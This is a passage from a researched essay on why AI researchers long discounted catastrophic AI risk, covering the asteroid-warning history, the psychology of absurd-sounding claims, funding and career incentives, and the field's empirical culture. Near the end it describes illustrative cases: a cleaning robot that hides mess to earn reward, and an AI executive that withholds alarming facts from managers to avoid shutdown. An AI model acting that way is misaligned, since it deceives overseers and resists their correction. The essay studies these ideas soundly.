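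People mocked the warnings about asteroids because of who was giving them, as well as because the danger sounded strange. At a workshop at Los Alamos in 1992, Edward Teller and other supporters of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme discussed how to use its technology against asteroids. The organisers kept reporters out, and commentators concluded that old Cold Warriors were looking for a new enemy. The commentators had some grounds for suspicion, because one influential analysis greatly exaggerated the danger from small objects, which burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off their report. He thinks NASA refused to have much to do with the subject partly because of the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. The NASA official responsible also thought that work on the hazard would compete for money he wanted to spend on basic science.

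In March 1993 Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy discovered a comet that Jupiter's gravity had torn to pieces. In July 1994 the pieces crashed into the planet, leaving dark marks as big as the Earth that anyone could see through a small telescope. In NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* (2019), the astronomer Heidi Hammel calls the collision "a sort of punch in the gut". Chapman agrees that it made the public see cosmic impacts as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity.

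The money still took years to arrive. Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last fragments had hit Jupiter. Shoemaker's committee proposed a ten-year programme costing about $60 million, but in August 1995 NASA passed the plan on and recommended against starting it because its budget was under pressure. Public interest had faded by then, and Congress held no hearings. In March 1998 astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. Congress held hearings in May, just before the release of the comet film *Deep Impact* and two months before the asteroid film *Armageddon*. NASA then promised to roughly double its spending on searches. That year Congress also directed it to find 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and NASA says it had done so by the end of 2010.

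### What overcame the laughter

Craters, dated rocks and counts of asteroids persuaded planetary scientists that the impact hazard was real, but columnists and officials still laughed at it. Morrison's committee made a detailed case for a search in 1992, but according to testimony published by SpaceRef (2002), there was still very little support for dealing with the hazard outside the congressional committee that had requested the study. The comet gave everyone else a precedent, which answered the question Yeomans remembered. Even then, it took a false alarm four years later to make Congress act again. It must have helped that the remedy was cheap, since a few telescopes would greatly reduce the uncertainty and nobody had to give up anything valuable.

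Fiction seems to have helped the asteroid researchers more than it hurt them. NASA's first search committee took its name, Spaceguard, from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, partly credits the two films of 1998 for political support. Chapman called *Armageddon* "preposterous in almost every respect", but thought both films were making people take the danger more seriously. The films do not seem to have set the search back, which suggests that a silly film is not enough to discredit a serious danger.

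The parallel with AI is imperfect. People who laughed at asteroid risk after 1990 were ignoring a probability that scientists had already calculated from physical evidence, and nobody had made such a calculation for AI. The asteroid case does show that educated people can keep laughing at a risk after the evidence for it is strong. It also suggests that a visible example may persuade them when an argument has not.

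### What experiments have found

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published a report on how films, books and the press portray AI. They concluded that popular stories exaggerate both the hopes and the fears, focus too much on human-shaped robots, and could misinform public debate about research and regulation. The report is good evidence about the stories people had been hearing, but it dealt mainly with the public and cannot show that the stories changed the mind of anyone who built AI systems.

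The closest thing to a direct test of the social claim is a 2016 survey on communicating AI risk by Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Yampolskiy reproduces its advice for speaking to general audiences, which is to avoid science-fiction stories unless the speaker expects the added interest to outweigh the harm to the field's perceived importance and its researchers' credibility. This supports the idea that the association with science fiction reduces credibility, though with a lay audience.

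In a later survey of 1,015 Americans, however, *Science fiction, science news, and attitudes toward speculative technologies*, Brewer and Cuddy found that people who became more absorbed in science fiction were more likely to think that humans would upload minds to computers and make other planets habitable. The survey can't show which came first, since people who expect such things may enjoy the genre more. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a technology's appearance in fiction makes it harder to believe in.

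Studies of how to raise concern have produced mixed results. An experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggested that vivid stories may be effective, particularly when they put a human face on the danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group and those about jobs and children did best. Absurdity is one possible reason, but the paper suggests others, including a reluctance to think about death and the difficulty of grasping exponential growth. People can also believe a message without being moved to act on it.

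In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought the step from peace to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to extinction. Many more gave the opposite answer when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. This suggests that people don't naturally dwell on what would be lost in extinction, which might help to explain inattention to the risk. However, the researchers asked only how bad extinction would be, not how likely it was.

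None of these studies tested machine-learning researchers. An experimenter could give one group of researchers an argument for the risk in technical language and another group the same argument with a reference to the Terminator. If the social explanation is right, the second group should be less willing to discuss the risk in public, even if both groups find it equally probable.

### Laughter at the White House

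The best-known public laughter came from outside the field. On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Doocy said that, according to an expert, "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause in AI development. People in the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery before giving a general answer about the government's work on AI.

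People worried about the risk have often cited this as an example of how the world treats their warnings. But it is one anecdote, and the reporters may have laughed because they found the claim absurd, because Doocy's manner was deadpan, or because they were uncomfortable. They were also political journalists, who had no particular reason to know the arguments.

But people also learn from others' laughter how to react. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone in the room, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those who shared the room with two actors who ignored the smoke. If scorn for AI risk spread through the field in a similar way, most researchers need not have found the idea absurd. It would have been enough for a few prominent ones to joke about it while the rest looked to others for how to react. That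 would fit the mild private estimates in the surveys better than each researcher applying the absurdity heuristic independently.

### Strangeness as a filter

Researchers who ignored the idea because it sounded strange have a good defence, since most strange claims are false. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky published *Worlds in Collision*, a bestseller which claimed that Venus was ejected from Jupiter and passed close to the Earth in biblical times. Astronomers scoffed at it, and they were right. A scientist who carefully investigated every such theory would have no time for other work. LessWrong's page on the *Absurdity heuristic* calls this shortcut "very useful as a form of epistemic hygiene".

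Yudkowsky replied that the absurdity heuristic has a terrible record as a guide to the future. In his 2007 post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, he claimed that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd. One of his examples was the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers in 1913 called it absurd to claim that he would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. A reader commenting on the post objected that such examples are self-selected, because we remember the absurd predictions that came true and forget the ones that didn't. Another quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown.

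How well a sceptic does by dismissing absurd-sounding predictions depends on how many come true. Suppose a sceptic gives each of ten such predictions a 1% chance. One way to score forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. If one of the ten predictions comes true, the sceptic scores about 0.009. Someone who gave each a 10% chance scores 0.039, and someone who said "I don't know" and gave each an even chance scores 0.001. The sceptic was overconfident but still did much better than the person who professed ignorance. If two of the ten come true, however, the sceptic's score falls to 0.00009, about a tenth of the score of the person who professed ignorance.

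Yudkowsky's claim is therefore correct only if more than about 15% of the predictions that people dismissed in this way came true. Nobody has made a fair count, so his claim remains unproved. Still, the arithmetic supports the weaker conclusion that sounding strange is a good reason to give a prediction a low probability, but not a tiny one.

Yudkowsky's condition about the distant future is the one of his three that applies most clearly to AI. No known law lets anyone calculate what an advanced AI would do in the way one can calculate that a balloon will rise. The abstract arguments for a catastrophe had gaps, so they were not enough by themselves to justify setting aside a first impression. Doubting our intuitions about the distant future removes one reason for confident disbelief, but it gives no positive reason to expect a catastrophe.

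The heuristic should also have had less effect on AI researchers than on almost anyone else. Yudkowsky himself lists thinking machines among the things that strike people as absurd, but the founders of AI had devoted their careers to building them. Their successors may have lost that ambition, but three-quarters of the senior researchers who replied to Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll still expected superintelligence eventually, so they had already accepted the part of the story that outsiders find hardest to believe.

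A busy person can reasonably use strangeness to decide what to read first, but not to decide what is false. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander imagines someone who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to think about. That person is clearly wrong to do so, and Alexander rejects the excuse that other people can be relied on to correct him, comparing it to telling a child to ask a grown-up for the answer to a maths problem. A researcher in 2005 had some excuse for dismissing AI risk as absurd, because few specialists had examined it and there was no obvious expert to ask. That excuse was much weaker by 2015, when Stuart Russell, whose textbook many of these researchers had studied from, was arguing for taking the risk seriously.

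## Career incentives, funding and self-image

Astronomers had very little to lose by taking the risk from asteroids seriously, but AI researchers who took the risk of catastrophe seriously would have had to doubt the work that paid their salaries and made their names. It is natural to suspect that they dismissed the risk out of self-interest.

People often call all of this "incentives", but the word covers three separate mechanisms:

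- Money could bias researchers because salaries, grants and company funding depend on the public welcoming AI.
- Career pressure could keep them away from the subject, if journals rejected papers on the risk and departments did not hire or promote the people who wrote them.
- Self-image could make the idea hard to accept, because it hurts to think that one's life's work may be destructive, as Yoshua Bengio has since said of himself.

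Career incentives, funding and self-image could bias researchers without making them dishonest. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, and people rarely notice themselves doing it. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that we ask whether we can believe a welcome claim, but whether we must believe an unwelcome one. A researcher might dismiss the argument that AI could escape human control after finding one real gap in it, yet accept that people can always switch a machine off without looking for gaps. Both judgements would be sincere, but biased because the researcher checked one argument harder than the other.

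Money and self-image would both work by biasing researchers' reasoning, but career pressure can have an effect without bias, because it changes what people study and who stays in the field. A doctoral student who finds the argument for catastrophe risk plausible may still write a thesis on image recognition, because examiners know how to judge one, and ten years later may be an expert who has never studied the risk. Suppose that 20 out of 100 students take the risk seriously, and that half of them leave the field because they can't find jobs working on it, compared with a tenth of the other 80. That leaves 10 worried researchers and 72 unworried ones, so the worried share falls from 20% to about 12% even though nobody has changed their mind.

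Funding, career pressure and self-image should leave different evidence. If funding matters most, the people with the most money at stake should be the least worried. If career pressure matters most, researchers should admit to more concern in anonymous surveys than in public, and those with secure jobs should speak up first. Self-image should make researchers reluctant to blame the technology itself, even when they agree that it does harm.

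### What sponsorship does to medical research

The best evidence that money can sway honest experts comes from medicine, where analysts can compare differently funded studies of similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000. The Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

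The sponsored studies did not look worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Cochrane inferred that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks don't detect. The bias could come from choices that are within the rules, such as which rival treatment to test a drug against.

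Some of the gap may reflect good judgement, since companies have reason to fund trials of products they already expect to work. The same doubt applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they co-funded. Cochrane rated its own evidence on results as moderate quality and its evidence on conclusions as low quality.

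This research is independent evidence because accepting it doesn't require assuming that AI is dangerous. It shows that money can shift careful experts' conclusions, but not that this happened in AI, where there was no trial to run and no single product to approve.

A bias as small as the one in medicine would also give little support to an error theory. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the experts' dismissal lowered an outsider's estimate from 20% to about 8%. If money made experts 1.27 times as likely to dismiss a real risk, their chance of dismissing it would rise from 30% to 38%, and the outsider's estimate would be just under 10%. To explain away most of the experts' testimony, money would have to distort judgement far more in AI than it seems to in drug trials.

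### Company money in computer science

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for financial ties to 14 large technology companies. They could establish the direct funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When they also counted past jobs, including internships, and support during graduate training, 125 of the 148 professors they could classify (84%) had some financial tie.

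These percentages leave out more than 40% of the professors, whose funding the researchers could not establish. If none of them had received a grant or award, the 52% would fall to 29%. The four departments are also among the richest and best connected in the world. Even so, financial ties to the companies were common in leading departments.

The figures don't show whether the money changed anyone's opinion. Testing that would require comparing the views of funded professors with those of similar professors who had no company money, which Abdalla and Abdalla did not do. They said they could not prove any intention to influence academics, but argued that influence does not require intention, because professors who need grants will tend to propose work that funders like.

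Among professors working on AI whose direct funding was known, 58% had received company money. The figure was also 58% among those who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI. Company money evidently did not stop professors from writing about the harms of AI, which counts against a simple version of the theory. Abdalla and Abdalla would answer that the money shaped which harms professors wrote about and encouraged them to treat unfairness as a technical problem with a technical solution. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds.

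It is also unclear whether the companies wanted anyone to dismiss the risk of catastrophe. One of the 14 was OpenAI, whose head later signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, took up the tobacco comparison in 2018. He asked whether scepticism about superintelligence might become a political tool, expressed in public for some purpose other than getting at the truth. He wrote that companies might cast doubt on the danger to avoid regulation, as cigarette makers did, or that academics might play down talk of superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and grants.

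Baum found only hints of either. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate looked to him like honest disagreement. Of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence in a survey he cited, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. His examples of possible political scepticism included remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and a 2018 essay by Peter Bentley, one of the more scornful researchers to answer Alexander Kruel's questions. Bentley urged readers not to fear AI but to marvel at the specialists who build it.

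Baum compared AI companies to tobacco companies, mainly as a warning about the future. Like the tobacco companies, AI companies have large profits to protect and an uncertain science to exploit. But historians know what the cigarette makers intended because lawsuits exposed their internal documents. Without similar documents from AI companies, Baum's analogy shows only that they had a motive and the means, and Kayser-Bril's opposite theory about them shows only the same.

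### Whether company staff worry less

The most detailed comparison suggests that researchers at AI companies are more worried than those at universities. If money drove dismissal, they should be less worried, since they earn more from AI and would lose more if governments restricted it. The comparison is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the results. Seven of the researchers worked at companies building the most advanced AI systems, four had left such companies, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

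Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research and so set off an intelligence explosion. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to AI that could do their jobs, while academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who thought it possible but were not very concerned were mostly academics. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work and that their leaders encouraged this.

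The study is small, and its sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. Of the 25 who took part, ten came through personal contacts, including a training programme in AI safety, or through other participants' recommendations. One person developed the categories for analysing the transcripts and used an AI system to sort some of the answers. David Krueger, whose error theory began this inquiry, is one of the study's three researchers. Also, the main disagreement was about how fast AI will improve, and someone who expects slow progress can still fear the result.

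Larger surveys show little difference between researchers in industry and academia. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. When asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better than people, industry respondents gave a median probability of nearly 13% to an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10% in academia, and both groups gave 5% to an "extremely bad" one.

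Two other surveys give the money theory some support. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in mid-2024. Those working in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But "risks" here could mean anything from false news to lost jobs, and only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry.

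The other, much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked 111 people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Respondents in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, but the industry group had fewer than 20 members, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents were less inclined than academics to agree that safety work wastes time.

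O'Donovan and colleagues also asked about the use of other people's text and images to train AI models. AI companies have an obvious financial interest in this issue, because they use enormous amounts of such material and asking each creator for permission would be very expensive. Yet 43% of researchers in industry thought that companies should have to get explicit permission, compared with 47% of those in universities. "Industry" included many firms that don't train large models, so most of these respondents may have had nothing to lose. Still, working for a company does not seem to have shifted their opinions far towards its interests.

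### Why the academics were more sceptical

A defender of the money theory can reply that worried people choose to work at AI companies. Field's later essay on the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), lists this among the explanations his participants gave. People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join the companies building it. Suppose those who join initially put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, and those who stay in universities put it at 5%. If company pay then lowered the joiners' estimate to 10%, it would still be twice the academics' estimate, and a survey comparing the two groups would miss the effect of pay.

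A study that followed the same researchers before and after they changed jobs would reveal such an effect. The four interviewees who had left leading companies had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was. This is too little evidence to settle the question.

Company researchers may also have known more. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remembered the arguments for why progress would stall, and had watched them "turn out to be false". If this is why their views differed from those of academics, the academics were reasoning sensibly from what they could see, and no theory about incentives is needed. This would explain a disagreement about the speed of progress better than one about its dangers, because researchers can see a system improve quickly without learning whether people can control it.

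Some participants were less charitable to the companies and pointed out that exaggerating what AI can do pleases investors.

Academics may also have faced penalties for discussing AI risk. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A company researcher said academics felt they couldn't talk about the subject because they would "lose funding or something".

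These remarks are the most direct evidence for the career mechanism, but they are only a few opinions, and the one about funding is vague and comes from someone outside academia. Records would be much stronger evidence, such as conference acceptance rates for papers on catastrophic risk and for other papers with equal review scores, or the later careers of students who chose the subject. Before 2023, researchers' confidential answers differed from the field's public statements. That gap fits the career mechanism, but it fits equally well if researchers only misjudged their colleagues' opinions.

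Career pressure would also help explain why many more researchers supported safety work than worked on it themselves. A researcher can sincerely think that a subject deserves more work and still leave it to someone with a permanent job. But most respondents to the 2016 survey also ranked work on the problem of badly specified goals below other work in the field, which may have been reason enough to avoid it.

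A theory of incentives that combines money and career pressure is too easy to defend. Concern for reputation can explain why academics were more sceptical than company staff, but salaries could have explained the opposite result. Because the theory fits either result, neither supports it. To be worth testing, it must specify in advance which incentive is stronger for which people. Baum's tobacco comparison suggests a version that does this, but the evidence so far is against it.

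### The wish to think well of one's work

Self-image is the hardest of the mechanisms to test, because it should affect company researchers and academics alike. Anyone who has spent twenty years making machines more capable has a reason to hope that this was a good thing to do, whoever paid for it. Comparing companies with universities therefore doesn't rule the mechanism out, but it is a weak test.

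The self-image explanation predicts that researchers will prefer to put the blame elsewhere. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use it, whether maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking. Smaller shares concerned problems with the technology or with the people who make it. O'Donovan and colleagues saw some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. Researchers might give such answers to protect their self-image, or because they had noticed that most of the harms AI was doing in 2024 involved human misuse.

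Other answers fit the theory badly. Two-thirds of the same researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. Nearly a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to build such weapons. About 3,000 Google employees had already acted on similar views in 2018, when they signed a petition against the company's work on a Pentagon image-analysis project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

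So researchers could accept that AI might be destructive, and some were willing to risk their income over it. But refusing to build a weapon is easier on a person's self-image than doubting the whole field. An engineer who turns down the Pentagon can return to other AI work with a clear conscience, and may even think more highly of that work. Someone who comes to believe that general progress in AI is dangerous would have to leave the field to work with a clear conscience.

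### Before there was much money

The field's history is also a problem for the money theory. Technology companies began competing for machine-learning researchers with very high salaries only after deep learning took off in 2012. Claude Shannon had set the danger aside in 1963, and the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public in 2009, when few researchers could expect to become rich from AI. In the paper on their 2012–13 poll, Müller and Bostrom noted that some people ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

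The surveys show no sign that dismissal increased as salaries rose, as it should have if money were the main cause. The median probability that ESPAI respondents gave to the worst outcome did not fall between 2016 and 2022. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 68% did when Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019. Part of that rise may come from a change of definition. The 2016 survey listed research on long-term existential risks as an example of safety work, whereas the 2019 survey described safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Even so, these figures give little sign of growing indifference. By 2026, when the sums at stake were larger than ever, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public warning about automating AI research, according to Field.

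The theory's defenders reply that other causes, such as the rapid improvement of AI, may have raised concern faster than funding reduced it. They also argue that a poor field can have as strong a financial motive as a rich one, because a laboratory that depends on a single grant could lose its funding by alarming the people who award it. Donald Michie's threatened laboratory in Edinburgh is the best example.

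People have a financial motive to dismiss a warning only if it threatens their income. Cigarette makers began their campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer in the 1950s, after reports of it had frightened customers and sales had fallen. Before 2023, warnings of an AI catastrophe did not stop customers from buying AI products, and hardly any politician proposed restricting research because of them. Researchers who ignored the warnings in 2005 or 2015 were therefore protecting very little money. The motive became much stronger once governments started to take the risk seriously, so it better explains any dismissal after 2023 than dismissal in the decades before.

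## An empirical culture that discounted speculative argument

Even a researcher with no money or reputation at stake might have dismissed the warnings for offering the wrong kind of evidence. Machine-learning researchers settle most disagreements by experiment, but the case for an AI catastrophe consisted almost entirely of arguments about machines nobody had built. David Krueger had this in mind when he wrote that no safe experiment could settle whether an AI system would kill everyone.

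Krueger also claimed that many researchers did not know the arguments. Those researchers may accept the arguments when they first hear them, but researchers who distrust that whole style of argument will discount them however often they hear them.

### How machine learning settles disagreements

In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety later published the one-sentence statement on extinction, described the field for people who hoped to influence it. In their account, progress depends on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an automatic way of scoring the answers. The most influential one, ImageNet, is a large collection of labelled photographs, and methods are ranked by how many photographs not used in training they label correctly. Anyone can rerun the test, so a student can refute a professor's theory with a good score.

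Theory has a poor record in machine learning. Hendrycks and Woodside recall that very able people spent years treating computer vision as a branch of applied mathematics, until deep learning made most of their work irrelevant. The new methods came largely from trial and error, and researchers often cannot explain why a technique works even after testing it. Most promising ideas fail, so running an experiment is usually quicker than trying to predict its result.

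Researchers cannot reliably judge ideas by reading about them. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about 78% if decisions had been random.

People who train in an empirical field like machine learning learn that a clever argument about how a learning system will behave is probably wrong. The argument for catastrophe appeared mostly in books and essays, many by philosophers, and there was no benchmark or system to test it on. Researchers could set it aside as they would any other untested idea.

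Independent evidence can support this explanation, because the habit of discounting speculative argument arose for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and anyone can document it without assuming that the risk is real. The habit would also lead researchers to dismiss sound arguments about future machines as readily as bad ones, in which case their dismissal would be weak evidence against the risk.

This explanation fits the dates less well. Many leading AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s worked much as logicians do. Pat Hayes, who later put the probability of extinction at zero, was known for trying to express common sense in formal logic. In the 1990s and 2000s machine-learning researchers prized mathematics and statistics, and Hendrycks and Woodside complain that universities hired many professors for skills that proved of little use in deep learning. The distrust of theory that they describe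 took over the field only after 2012, when researchers had already been neglecting the risk for half a century.

### Engineers and philosophers

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who entered the field in 2011, gave the clearest account of the clash in a series of essays in 2022. He contrasted an "engineering" approach to AI risk with a "philosophy" approach. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or small but likely to grow. Philosophers start from the most advanced system they can imagine and ask how it would behave. They are willing to use thought experiments, such as the paper-clip machine, that no current system could act out.

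Engineers and philosophers both think that systems with badly chosen objectives are a growing problem, but for different reasons. An engineer would cite Facebook's recommendations, and a philosopher would cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They disagree more about which failures matter. Engineers take a self-driving car's mistakes on unfamiliar roads very seriously, while philosophers expect more data to fix them and worry instead about tasks for which people could not supply the right answers even in principle. Steinhardt found that committed engineers tended to see the philosophers as confused, while committed philosophers thought most engineering work was irrelevant. He estimated the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophy approach at about 0%.

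Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineers' side, and he used their own evidence to argue that they should listen to the philosophers. Learning systems have repeatedly gained new kinds of ability as they grew. Hendrycks and Woodside cite BERT, the 2018 language model, which researchers could not easily train to do addition. Within a year they could train RoBERTa to do it, although it differed from BERT mainly in having learned from ten times as much data. A forecast based on BERT would have missed this change. Experience with machine learning is therefore a reason to expect surprises, and thought experiments are one of the few ways to think about a system that differs in kind from any that exists.

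A reader of Steinhardt's essay *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* objected that all its evidence came from engineering, and asked for any case in which the philosophers had predicted better. Steinhardt replied that both approaches had strengths. He thought researchers by default relied about 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy when making predictions, and he favoured something closer to an even split. The objection still has force, because the surprises described in the essay show that extrapolation can fail but not that philosophical argument does any better.

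To test researchers' tastes more directly, Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave eight essays and talks to 28 randomly chosen authors from three leading conferences for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Steinhardt's essays came first, and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last. The researchers complained that some pieces were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fear, and offered too little empirical evidence.

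The cultural explanation predicts this result, but the pilot was small and the pieces differed in more than style. A commenter on the results pointed out that the best-liked pieces also made milder claims about extinction, so readers who disliked Carlsmith's talk may have disliked its conclusion rather than its style.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, including Steinhardt, restated much of the worry in terms that engineers could accept. They published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about "accidents", by which they meant harmful behaviour that results from poor design and that nobody intended. They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

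- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the quickest route goes through it.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up or stops looking.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check every decision, so the robot must learn from occasional feedback which stray objects are rubbish and which belong to someone.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
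- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed experiments on each problem. They also argued that there was usually no need to bring up superintelligence and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Yet the problems were closely related to the older worry about superintelligence. A robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up and a machine that turns the world into paper clips both do what their designers rewarded rather than what the designers wanted. Oversight also becomes harder as a system becomes more capable than the people checking it.

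The paper gave researchers something to measure, and others did the same. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented four problems as ready for research, including how to make systems withstand hazards and how to steer what they do. The number of articles on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. That count includes posts on a specialist forum where most readers were already worried about AI risk, so it is stronger evidence that safety research grew than that the rest of the field accepted it.

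Researchers could work on all of these problems without changing their minds about extinction, since a robot that breaks vases is worth fixing regardless of that risk. This may help explain why support for safety research grew between the 2016 survey and the 2019 survey, which described safety more broadly.

Some worried researchers left their main concern out of what they wrote for colleagues. Hendrycks explained in 2022 that he and his co-authors had written *Unsolved Problems* for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". This is good evidence of what a well-informed insider expected from the field. He may have been too pessimistic, given how much private concern researchers reported in that year's ESPAI. If so, his caution helped sustain the misunderstanding. The paper gave privately worried readers no sign that its authors shared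 their concern, and it did not explain the argument for catastrophe to readers who had never met it.

### Whether researchers knew the arguments

One test is whether researchers knew about instrumental convergence, the thesis that machines with very different goals would seek similar means. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both be more likely to succeed if they kept running and nobody changed their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008, and Bostrom later named it.

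In February and March 2022, Gates put this argument to 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. In one example, an AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans. It notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it writes its managers a memo that leaves out whatever might alarm them. Gates also asked about the broader argument that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

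About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so Krueger was right that many researchers did not know this work, even in 2022. But once they heard the arguments, more than half of those who responded to each one called it valid at some point in the conversation (55 of 95 for the broader argument and 55 of 91 for the one about shutdown).

Thirty of the people who accepted the broader argument had not heard of AI alignment before. Roughly half of these newcomers accepted it, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who already knew the term. If the field's culture had taught its members to reject all such arguments, far fewer newcomers should have agreed. Some may only have been polite to an interviewer who was obviously worried, and calling an argument valid is much weaker than expecting a catastrophe.

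The people who disagreed mostly gave practical reasons. They thought that designers would not give a system such an objective, engineers would test it before release, or people would supervise it. These objections resemble Ben Garfinkel's point that engineers shape a system's goals and abilities together, and they address the argument's content rather than its style. The cultural explanation better fits what researchers were willing to do. Some said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems before working on it, and almost all of those who were interested wanted to learn more first or have a specific research question.

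In the interviews, 57% of computer vision researchers and 56% of those who worked on mathematics or theory did not accept the broader argument, compared with only 30% in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by pursuing rewards. If a culture of benchmarks caused the dismissal, vision researchers should have been the most dismissive, because benchmarks matter most in their field, and theorists should have been more receptive. Reinforcement learning researchers often see programs exploit a badly chosen reward, so the argument may have described a problem they already knew. Each group had only about 20 people, and Gates warned that the comparisons between subfields were too chaotic to trust.

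If researchers absorb the field's habits gradually, those with longer careers should be more dismissive. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that, in the 2022 ESPAI data, people with five years' experience or less were more worried about advanced AI. In Gates's interviews, however, the people who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a little younger.

### Two clusters of opinion

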